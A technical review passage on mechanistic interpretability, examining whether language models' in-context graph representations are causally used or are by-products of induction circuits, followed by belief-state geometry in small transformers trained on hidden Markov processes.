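Arditi plotted single occurrences from the intact model in the plane of the class means and found clusters that are direct evidence of previous-token mixing. Occurrences of "math" after "plane" tend to lie between the class means of "math" and "plane", and those after "egg" between the class means of "math" and "egg". Arditi reports the same for all other pairs. The grid has 48 ordered pairs of neighbors, all equally frequent in a long walk, so each cluster contains about four of the 200 plotted points.

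The toy model predicts this pattern and relates each cluster's position to the strength of the mixing. Suppose a head adds the predecessor's vector at strength s, so that "math" after "plane" becomes math + s·plane. On a ring, the point then lies s/(1 + s) of the way from its own class mean to the predecessor's, apart from a small outward shift. This is halfway when s = 1 and a fifth of the way when s = 0.25.

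The plot matches the predicted direction, but Arditi does not measure how far the clusters lie from their class means. That distance would show how much of the predecessor's vector reaches layer 26 in the plane of the map. The toy model could then use a realistic strength instead of the full strength that produces such a clear grid.

The clusters also don't show that the head responsible attends only to the preceding word. In a random walk, words from a few steps back are also nearby on the grid, so a head that attends to several recent words would pull each point in a similar direction. Coloring the points by the word two steps back would help distinguish the two cases.

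### Removing the plane of the map

jackransome reproduced the grid and tried several graphs that Park and colleagues had not used. The model learned to predict neighbors on these graphs as well, and PCA recovered their structure. One map looked like a three-dimensional shape seen from the side. To jackransome, this suggested that the model builds its representation in whatever number of dimensions suits the graph.

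Neighbor mixing would have the same effect without a preset number of dimensions. The corners and edges of a cube, for example, form a graph with three equally smooth patterns. Mixing makes all three equally strong, so any plot of two components shows a flat view of the cube.

The plane of the map changes when the same words move to new positions, and jackransome found that it also changes when different words replace them. Any removal therefore has to target one arrangement of words. For the original arrangement, jackransome ran a second PCA on the axes of the planes from ten walks. The first three components explained 93.3% of the variation among the axes. Two would have been enough if the planes had been identical. jackransome then removed the subspace spanned by these three components while the model read ten new texts of 1,500 words. A separate experiment removed the top 32 previous-token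 heads, which the post calls "copy heads", both alone and together with the subspace.

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| Subspace of the map | 69.5% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads and subspace of the map | 20% |
| Chance, according to jackransome | 18.8% |

The 28% is close to the 30% that Arditi reports. The chance level of 18.8% is the average number of neighbors, three, divided by 16. A random walk visits words with more neighbors more often, which raises the score for uniform guessing to 19.8%. Removing both the heads and the subspace therefore leaves the score no higher than chance.

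The fall to 69.5% shows that the model uses information in this subspace, but that information may not be the map. In the toy model's ring of apple, bird, milk and sand, the map lies in the plane spanned by the differences a − m and b − s. Projected onto this plane, the starting vectors already form a square in ring order before any mixing. Mixing makes this plane the one with the most variance, so PCA picks it out. Removing the plane turns both a and m into (a + m)/2, so the rest of the model receives the same vector for apple and milk.

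Sixteen words differ in up to 15 directions, so removing three of those directions would only make the words harder to tell apart. That could still confuse an induction circuit, which has to recognize earlier occurrences of the current word. The drop of about 20 percentage points therefore fits both the view that the model uses the map and the view that the map is a by-product.

The random control does not address this problem. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random three-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, so removing it barely changes any word's representation. A better control would remove directions along which the 16 words differ just as much but that don't reflect the grid's layout. If accuracy fell as much, the loss of word identity would explain the result.

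Removing directions can also produce unusual activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common ways of altering a model's representations often move them away from the values that occur naturally. They consider this harmless if it does not affect later layers, but not if it activates pathways that normal inputs leave unused. Here, the removal moves all 16 words to the same point in the subspace, where few of them would normally be. jackransome does not say at which layer the directions were removed. Removing them in an early layer could disrupt the search for earlier word pairs, while removing them in a late layer would mainly affect how the model turns its representations into predictions.

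jackransome presents these results as a partial reply to Arditi, but describes Arditi's evidence as showing that removing induction heads destroys both performance and geometry. In Arditi's own text, the geometry survives that removal and disappears only with the previous-token heads. jackransome may mean the whole induction circuit, since the post also attributes neighbor mixing to induction heads. The distinction matters because the survival of the map is the main evidence against mixing by word identity.

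jackransome also removed the top two previous-token heads together with the subspace, to test whether the subspace matters only because of what previous-token heads write to it. The losses from the two removals added up. jackransome concluded that something besides these two heads helps build the map, that the heads also contribute in other ways, and that the map is a significant part of how they improve predictions.

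The losses may have added up because the words' own vectors lie partly in the subspace, whether or not any head has mixed them. The experiment with 32 heads fits this explanation. Removing that many previous-token heads eliminates the visible grid in Arditi's plots, but in jackransome's runs, removing the subspace as well still lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%. If the grid also disappeared in those runs, the further loss must come from something else in the subspace, such as the identity of the words.

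## Whether the model uses the map

Researchers can recover a graph from a model's activations, but this does not show whether the model uses that map. Three claims need separate evidence: that the activations contain enough information to recover the graph, that the map affects the model's next-word predictions, and, most ambitiously, that the model can use the map for a task other than continuing the walk.

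The plots and energy measurements support only the claim about recovery. Lepori and colleagues define terms for the other two claims in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. A representation is deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert otherwise. It is flexibly deployable if it also helps cause responses in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a new task.

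The claim that the model uses the map to predict the next word could mean two things. The weaker claim is that the directions containing the map affect the prediction. The stronger claim is that the arrangement of the words affects it, so that the model predicts "bird" after "apple" because the two are close together on the map. jackransome removed the map's directions, but this also made the words harder to tell apart, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim.

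### The by-product argument

Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* calls the map "a byproduct of how the model solves the task". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Recalling word pairs is enough for the task, because every recalled successor is a valid neighbor.
2. Mixing is enough for the map, as the toy model shows.
3. The map therefore need not have any function in the task.

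The premises support only this cautious conclusion. To conclude that the map has no function, we must also assume that no later layer uses the arrangement, which neither premise covers. A by-product can still be used for something. The sound of a car engine is a by-product of combustion, but a driver can use it to decide when to change gear.

The premises also describe what recall and mixing could do, not what Llama-3.1-8B does. Removing heads gave some evidence that the model depends on both, but it didn't show that recall accounts for all of the model's accuracy.

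The argument is strongest as an appeal to simplicity. Previous-token heads and induction heads exist in many models, and together they could explain both the accuracy and the picture. Showing that the model also uses the map would require a result that these heads would not produce.

The clearest such result would be a correct prediction of a neighbor that has never followed the current word. Ordinary long walks leave no such neighbors to predict, because a 1,400-word walk on the 4×4 grid crosses each of the 24 edges about 58 times. Arditi acknowledges the related limit that the post covers only a task that word-pair recall can solve.

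### Belief curves

Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked for evidence of the map's use in texts that mix two graphs. Their analysis starts from a formula in Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. It treats a model as weighing two hypotheses about its text, for example that the labels "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings or that someone has reassigned them. After N examples of the new meanings, the log-odds in favor of the new hypothesis are

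$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here b is the model's initial bias, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The term am describes steering, which means adding a vector associated with the new hypothesis to the activations with strength m. Applying the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ to the log-odds gives the probability of the new behavior. The two hypotheses are equally likely at

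$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 0.12 after four examples, 0.5 after 16 and 0.88 after 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 0.5 from 16 to four.

The formula describes behavior well. On five sets of yes-or-no questions, its predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities at 0.98 on average. On financial sentences with reassigned sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96. The "dual nature" in the title refers to examples and steering as two ways of shifting the same belief. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe the work as evidence for Bayesian updating alongside induction circuits, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test those circuits.

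A good fit to this formula doesn't show whether the model is updating a belief or gradually copying. Suppose, as in the earlier example of imperfect copying, that a model puts k/(k + 3) of its probability on recalled successors after k appearances of a word. The odds are then k/3, so the log-odds grow with the logarithm of the text's length. When α is close to 1, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ also grows almost like a logarithm. The copying curve is therefore a limiting case of the belief curve, with a very large γ and a very negative b.

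### Grid and ring in the same text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B texts made of 100-word segments, each from a walk on either a 4×4 grid or a 16-word ring. They varied the share of ring segments and fitted belief curves to the accuracy on each graph. They assumed that the initial bias depends on how many bits it takes to list a graph's edges:

$$b_k = b_0 - \lambda\, C_k, \qquad C_k = (\text{number of edges}) \times \log_2 16.$$

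This gives 24 × 4 = 96 bits for the grid and 16 × 4 = 64 bits for the ring. A positive λ would mean the model needs more evidence to accept the more complex graph, while they argued that copying should give a λ near zero. The fitted λ was positive. The grid's crossing point also came later as the share of ring segments increased. They interpreted this delay as competition between two hypotheses.

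Neither result rules out copying. With only two graphs, λ is the difference between their initial biases divided by 32, so anything that makes the ring easier to learn produces a positive λ. Copying is easier on the ring because a walk along it keeps returning to the same few words. Return probabilities imply that in a long walk, the current word has appeared an average of 4.8 times in the previous 50 words on the ring, compared with 3.7 times on the grid. Copying would also explain the later crossing point, since a text with fewer grid segments contains fewer grid word pairs to copy.

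Another problem with the fit for overlapping vocabularies is that $b_0$ ended up at −15, the lowest value the search allowed. The researchers acknowledge that this may have distorted λ. A logarithmic copying curve would push the fit in this direction, although other causes are possible.

### Two maps from one mixing matrix

In one version of the experiment, the grid and the ring used the same 16 words in different arrangements. When each graph supplied half of the text, the researchers found both arrangements in the activations, in directions at right angles. They argued that an induction circuit would instead produce a blend of the two.

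But a blended mixing matrix can produce two separate maps. For example, ten words can form a ring, and a second ring can connect each word to the words three places away on the first. If each ring supplies half of the text, a word's average predecessor comes half from each ring. A pattern's λ, which measures how similar its values are for neighboring words, is then the average of its λ on the first ring and its λ on the second.

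| Pattern | Number of patterns | λ on first ring | λ on second ring | λ after blending | Variance after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave around the first ring | 2 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| One wave around the second ring | 2 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| Two waves around the first ring | 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| Two waves around the second ring | 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
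| Alternating | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

After one round of mixing with a single matrix, the four strongest patterns are the circles of the two rings, which together hold 74% of the variance. The two circles are exactly at right angles to each other. If the first ring supplies 60% of the text, its circle fills the first two principal components and the second ring's circle fills the next two.

The smooth patterns of a grid and a ring would overlap somewhat, so they would separate less cleanly. Even so, finding both graphs at once is not evidence against mixing. Finding them in different, perpendicular principal components is not informative either, because PCA always produces perpendicular components. The published figure shows the edges of both graphs on the same plots, and the researchers list measuring the angles between the subspaces as a next step.

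Their energy measurement also gives little support to the idea that the map develops together with the predictions. The normalized energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text got longer, but a better fit to the graph would have lowered it. They still write that geometry and behavior "move together", relying on the PCA plots.

### Patching and steering

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with its counterpart from another run. They paired a walk on one graph, the clean text, with a walk on the other, the corrupt text, so that both ended with the same word. They then ran the model on the corrupt text, replacing the residual stream at the final position with that of the clean run, one layer at a time. They measured how far the model's predictions shifted from the word's neighbors on the corrupt graph to its neighbors on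 the clean graph. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means complete transfer.

| Layer | Transfer of graph preference | Score for neighbors unseen in the corrupt text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The near-complete transfer at layer 30 would occur under almost any mechanism. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the final position, and little processing remains after layer 30 of 32, so replacing that vector replaces nearly everything that determines the answer.

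The most important result is in the last column, which covers neighbors in the clean graph that had never appeared next to the current word in the corrupt text. The score becomes positive by layer 26, so the patched model favors these neighbors over those in the corrupt graph. The researchers conclude that the activation carries more than the word pairs seen in the text.

However, only the corrupt text lacked these edges. The inserted activation came from the clean run, where a 1,400-word walk had crossed each edge dozens of times. An induction circuit could have retrieved the neighbors from that walk and written them into the residual stream before the researchers copied the activation. Ruling this out would require a clean walk that also avoids the tested edges.

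The steering vector is the average final activation over 1,000 grid texts minus the average over 1,000 ring texts. Adding it at five times its natural length to the activations for new ring texts moved the predictions 0.449 of the way toward the grid. A random vector of the same length moved them 0.019 of the way, and a vector from texts with shuffled labels moved them −0.006. The effect is therefore specific to the difference between the two kinds of text.

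At its natural length, though, the vector moved the predictions only 8.7% of the way. Most of the difference between grid and ring predictions must therefore depend on the particular word or text. A single vector added after every word also can't specify which neighbors belong to which word. If the words kept their places in the grid from one text to the next, the vector might simply favor words in the middle of the grid, which have more neighbors. The researchers found that predictions for unseen edges remained hard to steer.

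They conclude that structure inference and induction circuits work in parallel. Their results are compatible with that view, but recall and mixing alone could also explain each result.

### Moving the question to another part of the prompt

Lepori and colleagues tested the third claim, about using the map elsewhere. They used the four Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, in which they had reproduced the map. For each model and graph, they chose the text length, between 100 and 1,600 words, at which the late-layer representations best matched the graph.

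In their first experiment, the models continued a walk in two conditions. In the prefilled condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word in its reply. The models reliably chose valid words in the prefilled condition and struggled in the instruction condition. Their representations matched the graph about equally well in both, and extending the walk to 1,500 words didn't help.

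The by-product account predicts this difference. An induction head searches for earlier occurrences of the current token, which in the prefilled condition is the last word of the walk. In the instruction condition, formatting tokens come between that word and the answer, so the search starts from the wrong token. But a model that could use the map only at the position of the last word would fail in the same way. The experiment shows that a good map does not guarantee good answers a few tokens later, but it does not test whether the model uses the map while continuing a walk.

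### Adaptive world modeling

The second experiment introduced a new task, adaptive world modeling. After a random walk, the prompt lists pairs of words that follow a spatial rule, such as "move two steps down", and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. The words are arbitrary, so the pairs make sense only in relation to the graph. Most prompts contained ten example pairs, but those for the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid contained six because only eight valid pairs exist.

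For a one-step rule, the correct answer is a neighbor that has appeared next to the given word in the text. Guessing among such neighbors gives a baseline score of 53.3% on a 16-word line, 33.3% on the 4×4 grid and 31.2% on the 5×5 grid. All four models did poorly, and their best grid results were around 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 grid.

Even the model's 40% accuracy on the two-step rule may not come from using the graph. The rule's starting words are all in one half of the grid and its answers are all in the other, so no word is both a starting word and an answer. The six example pairs use 12 different words, and the question uses a thirteenth. A model that avoids repeating these words and guesses among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

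A control experiment tested whether the rules were too difficult. In the prompt, the researchers listed every word's coordinates and then gave the same kind of example pairs. Accuracy was much higher, above 75% for some models on the 4×4 grid. The models could often work out the rule when the layout was written down, so the main obstacle was getting the layout from the walk.

The words' representations matched the graph less well in the prompt's example pairs than in its walk, as measured by relative Dirichlet energy. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not carry the map over to the new task. Previous-token mixing would also produce this difference, because the token before each word is one of its graph neighbors in the walk but part of the formatting in the example pairs, where mixing adds no information about the graph.

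They conclude that the learned representations are "largely inert", a term they define in relation to the new tasks. They did not remove or change the map during ordinary continuation, so their results don't show whether it plays a causal role there.

### Reasoning models from 2025

Some models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they could reconstruct a graph in text even if their hidden representations were useless. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Each model received a 1,500-word walk on a grid or 1,500 pairs of neighbors on a line.

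Some of these models did well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models could apply the rules, since they scored close to 100% when the prompt listed the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which is easier than placing every word correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their results, but they still made mistakes.

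Written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with it turned off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when limited to 128 tokens of it. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, Flash has to rely on its hidden representations, which may be more accurate than its written attempts to reconstruct the graph.

### Demonstrations from other graphs

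In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail because they don't recognize what the task requires. They placed up to 32 solved problems before the real one. Each demonstration contained a walk of 48 to 80 words, example pairs for the rule "move two steps to the right", and the correct answer. They assigned the fruit names to new places in every demonstration, so copying an earlier answer would not help.

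Demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models, including three whose activations are not accessible. They helped even when they came from graphs with a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three demonstrations and kept every word in the same place.

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement, but not all of it. On the 4×4 grid, the example pairs and the question again rule out 13 of the 16 words. With more demonstrations, the models chose one of the remaining three words more often, which they could learn to do without using the graph. When they did choose one of the three, they were right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

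In a second control, the researchers shuffled the words in the final walk, which destroyed the information about neighbors. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, did almost as well on the shuffled walks as on the real ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus did clearly better on the real walks, and GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. The researchers told these three models to answer without explanation and turned their written reasoning off or to its lowest setting.

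The stronger models must therefore have used the order of the walk, but they could have done so without a map, for example by recalling the given word's neighbors and then those words' neighbors. The researchers excluded questions in which the answer appeared exactly two positions from the given word, but a model could still find the answer by searching through several recalled pairs.

### Reading the graph with a probe

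To look for the map inside the open models, the researchers trained a linear probe, which projects each word's representation onto a plane and predicts that words close together in the plane are neighbors. They scored it by the probability that a random pair of neighbors is closer together than a random pair of non-neighbors, which would be 0.5 by chance. At layer 20 of the smallest Qwen3 model, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, so demonstrations improved the answers without making the graph easier to recover from the representations.

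The demonstrations did change where the probe found the map. The plane it found with 0 demonstrations and the plane it found with 16 had an overlap of 0.34 at layer 20 and 0.19 at layer 36, where 1 means the planes are identical. The researchers suggest that demonstrations move the map to a place where later layers can read it more easily.

The probe has to use one plane for hundreds of arrangements of words, whereas PCA finds a separate plane for each arrangement. Even so, the probe may not have found a general coordinate system, because neighbor mixing brings neighbors closer together in almost every direction. In the toy model of the 4×4 grid, even a randomly chosen plane scores about 0.66. The chance level of 0.5 came from replacing the activations with random numbers. Projecting the real activations onto random planes instead would show how much the trained probe adds.

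### Erasing the probe's plane

To test whether the models used this information, Matsutani and colleagues removed the differences between words along the probe's plane, at every layer and for every word in the final walk. They then trained a new probe and removed its plane too, for 20 rounds in total. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions at right angles to the probe's, matching the size of the change. The table shows how much each removal lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on the 4×4 grid.

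| Model | Graph removed, no demonstrations | Random removed, no demonstrations | Graph removed, 16 demonstrations | Random removed, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Across three models and five graphs, demonstrations always increased the damage from removing the graph relative to the damage from removing random directions. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 cases. The researchers conclude that demonstrations make the models rely more on the map.

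The evidence is less clear when the two kinds of damage are considered separately. With demonstrations, the damage from random removal fell in all 15 cases, but the damage from removing the graph rose in only eight. In the smallest model on the 4×4 grid, removing the graph did slightly less damage with demonstrations than without them. The relative measure rose there only because the model had become much less sensitive to random removal. With 16 demonstrations, removing the graph did more damage than random removal in nine of the 15 cases, compared with one case without demonstrations.

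The effects are also small. A drop of 0.106 in log-probability reduces the probability of the correct answer by about 10%. These results could understate the map's role, because 20 rounds of removal did not erase the graph. In the smallest model, a newly trained probe still scored about 0.7 at layer 20. The Qwen3 models are also the ones that did almost as well on shuffled walks. GPT-6.1 Terra and the other closed models show the strongest behavioral evidence of using the graph, but researchers outside the companies cannot intervene on their activations.

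Two other measurements fit the idea that demonstrations make the map more available. The arrangement of the words in the example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded, matched the graph better as the number of demonstrations grew. In the middle and later layers, the position that produces the answer also shifted its attention from the example pairs to the walk. Neither measurement shows that the arrangement of the words caused the better answers.

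Lepori and colleagues gave their models no demonstrations from other arrangements, and the new study also finds that models do poorly under that condition. But the broader conclusion that language models cannot reliably use a structure learned from a walk no longer holds, because GPT-6.1 Terra could do so on small grids when it had enough demonstrations. It is unknown whether it used a map like the one in the PCA plots.

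### Positions that remain tenable

The map could still be a by-product that Llama-3.1-8B does not use to predict the next word. Recall explains most of the accuracy, mixing explains why the map appears, and the effects of interventions could come from changes to word identity or from recalled neighbors. The model probably does not need to form the map before it can predict neighbors, since accuracy starts to rise before the map is visible and stays well above chance without the map's main directions.

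Another possibility is that mixing creates the map and the model then makes some use of it. Induction heads could do this without a separate mechanism for reading maps. They find earlier occurrences of the current word by comparing vectors, and mixing makes the vectors of nearby words more similar. An induction head searching for "apple" might therefore partly match words that share neighbors with "apple" and retrieve what followed them.

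A walk that never crosses one chosen edge of the grid could test whether the model uses the map. A model relying only on recall would give the missing neighbor no more probability than any other word that had never followed the current one. If the arrangement influences the model, it should give that neighbor more probability than words farther away on the map. For new tasks, the equivalent test is to rearrange the words on the map without changing their identities and see whether the answers follow the new arrangement.

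## Running averages of the past as fractals, beliefs and coordinates

The maps of the grid show class means, but attention also averages at every position, and the weights determine what this average preserves. If the weights halve with each step back, the average encodes the order of the recent words, and the averages of all possible texts form a fractal. Equal weights preserve only how often each word occurred. Researchers have found both kinds of average in small transformers trained on artificial sequences.

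### Halving weights and the Sierpinski triangle

Suppose a text uses only the words apple, bird and milk, and their vectors are the corners of an equilateral triangle. The representation starts at the corner of the first word, and every further word moves it halfway toward that word's corner:

$$h_t = \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + \tfrac12 e(x_t).$$

After "apple bird milk", the representation is a mixture of ¼ apple, ¼ bird and ½ milk. The same words in the order "bird milk apple" give ¼ bird, ¼ milk and ½ apple. In a longer text, the latest word has a weight of ½, the one before it ¼, then ⅛, and so on.

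The latest word always makes up at least half of the mixture, so no text can reach the middle of the triangle, where every word's share is below half. This leaves three half-size triangles, one for each possible latest word. Each of these also has a hole in the middle, surrounded by three smaller triangles, one for each possible second-to-last word. Repeating this for earlier and earlier words produces the Sierpinski triangle. Two texts that end in the same ten words lie in the same small triangle, with sides 1/1,024 as long as the original's. Tiño and Dorffner (1999), in *Building Predictive Models from Fractal Representations of Symbolic Sequences*, used this kind of code for prediction, assuming that sequences with the same recent past tend to continue in similar ways.

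Choosing the corners at random gives the chaos game, which *Quantum Repeated Interactions and the Chaos Game* (2018) attributes to Michael Barnsley and defines for any step size. The three smaller triangles separate if each step keeps less than half of the old point and overlap if it keeps more than half. From two thirds upward, they cover the whole triangle. The pattern also depends on the number of corners. In *Chaos Game Representation* (2020), halving steps toward the four corners of a square fill it evenly instead of forming a fractal, but each point still encodes the order of the steps.

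If an attention head's scaled score for position j is j ln 2, its weights are proportional to 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each token gets half the weight of the next. At the third position, the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and by the tenth the latest token's weight is 0.5005. The scores depend only on position, so the head can use the same query everywhere. With an identity value-output map, the residual connection gives the latest token extra weight, which moves the three parts of the fractal further apart.

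### Belief states

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token at each step. A reader sees only the tokens, and the reader's belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far.

Most experiments on this question use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability p and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token for its current state with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

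For p = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the belief starts at 1/3 for each state. Reading an A changes it to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Before the next letter the process may move, which flattens the belief to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A second A multiplies these numbers by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities, reading token x changes it to

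$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. Dividing by the denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, rescales the result.

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible Mess3 texts gives a fractal. It resembles a Sierpinski triangle, but its parts are curved and distorted because the effect of each letter depends on the current belief.

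Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started the search for this shape inside transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a four-layer model with 64-dimensional vectors to predict the next letter of Mess3 texts. Their version of the process stays in its state 90% of the time and emits that state's letter 85% of the time. They then used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the final residual stream. The plotted predictions reproduced the fractal.

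In regression, the researcher chooses the shape in advance, so it needs stronger controls than PCA does. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the fitted points collapsed to the center of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the texts also worked on the remaining 80%. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the fit improved as the model's predictions did.

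A belief state can contain more information than the model needs to predict the next token. To test whether transformers keep this extra information, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits, followed by a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. The process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next bit but different later ones. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R², the share of variance the fit explains, was 0.95), but poorly matched differences in next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The full geometry appeared only in the combined residual streams of all layers.

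These results show that the belief can be read from the activations, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these representations to update its beliefs. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require this geometry.

### What one attention layer can compute

Exact updating is difficult for attention because each step depends on the result of the previous one. In the first layer, each earlier position supplies a vector that depends only on its own token and position, and the head takes a weighted sum of these vectors, so it cannot make the effect of one token depend on the tokens before it.

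Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what such a layer can compute instead. It starts from the belief before any text, π, and adds a separate correction for each token:

$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\bigl[\Pr(S_t \mid x_s) - \pi\bigr].$$

Here $\Pr(S_t \mid x_s)$ is the distribution over the current hidden state for a reader who has seen only the token at position $s$. They call the result a constrained belief.

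In Mess3, older letters count for less because the process may have changed state since. With p = 0.15, one step changes a state's probability b to 0.55b + 0.15, which multiplies its difference from 1/3 by 0.55. The correction from a letter n steps back is therefore 0.55ⁿ times as large as that from the latest letter. The general factor is 1 − 3p, which equals ½ when p = 1/6, so the weights then halve with each step back, as in the Sierpinski triangle.

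The table compares the two kinds of belief for p = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

| Text | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| AB | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| AA | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| AAA | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.83, 0.09, 0.09 |
| A repeated forever | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The constrained belief becomes overconfident when letters repeat, because each repeat counts as separate evidence. Its points therefore extend further toward the corners of the triangle than the exact points do. If α is greater than about 0.63, some of its values exceed one and are no longer probabilities.

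### The trained attention layer

Piotrowski and colleagues tested this prediction by training single-layer transformers on Mess3 with different values of p and α. For every possible text of up to ten letters, they recorded the residual stream twice, once between attention and the feed-forward network and once at the end.

PCA showed a fractal after attention that looks like the constrained beliefs, and a different one after the feed-forward network that looks like the exact beliefs. For p = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the plot of the first two components captures 89% of the variance after attention.

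The model's weights match the predicted mechanism. After the value-output map, the vectors for A, B and C form three clusters at the corners of a triangle. Attention depends almost entirely on distance, not the letters, and decays by a factor of about 1 − 3p per step.

A fractal after attention would be weak evidence on its own, because almost any decaying average of three vectors can produce one. The decay rate is more informative, since nothing in the architecture sets it to 1 − 3p. The theory also predicts that the first letter's value vector will be shorter than the others, as it is in the trained model. The second position has only two letters to divide its attention between, so it attends to the first letter much more strongly than later positions attend to their predecessors. The shorter vector offsets this and keeps the first letter's contribution at the right size.

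The embeddings at the first two positions lie along the predicted line but point in the opposite direction, for unexplained reasons. The predicted and trained shapes match closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6. They differ more as α moves further outside this range, although their overall structure remains similar.

The feed-forward network then turns constrained beliefs into nearly exact ones. For the text AAA, for example, it has to lower the probability of the first state from 0.83 to 0.79. Its only input is the vector at the current position, which is enough because a decaying average still encodes which letters came in which order. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the correction as a smooth stretching and compression of the fractal, but have no formula for it.

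Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a similar division of labor in another single-layer transformer, trained on a different three-state hidden Markov model. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and its output weights closely matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. A decaying average is also close to a short window, since with a decay factor of 0.55 the latest five tokens have 95% of the total weight.

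### Processes that need negative weights

If p is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3p is negative. For p = ½, the process always changes state, so an A emitted one step ago is evidence against the first state now. The corrections from successively older letters should then have the relative weights 1, −½, ¼, −⅛ and so on, but the softmax cannot produce negative weights.

The theory predicts that one head will fail here but two can succeed. With two, one can attend to letters at even distances and the other to letters at odd distances, while the two heads' value vectors point in opposite directions. Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained two-head models. Models with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions.

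### Equal weights on a walk

At the other extreme, if p were zero, the hidden state would never change and an old letter would be as informative as a new one, so the best weights would be equal. Equal weights are also best for computing a walker's position, because each move changes it by one step no matter when the walker made it.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies this case with 36 small transformers, each with one or two layers and one or two heads. Each token is a move left, right, up or down. A walk has 20 moves and must end at a given target, and the models see up to eight moves at a time. Here the walker moves on a grid in a plane, not a graph of words, and the models learn the grid's structure in training instead of from the prompt.

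In the trained models, the first attention layer averages almost evenly over the moves so far. If right is the vector (1, 0), left is (−1, 0), up is (0, 1) and down is (0, −1), the sum of the moves so far is the walker's position, and their average is that position divided by the number of moves.

| Moves so far | Position | Position divided by time |
|---|---|---|
| right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| right, right | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
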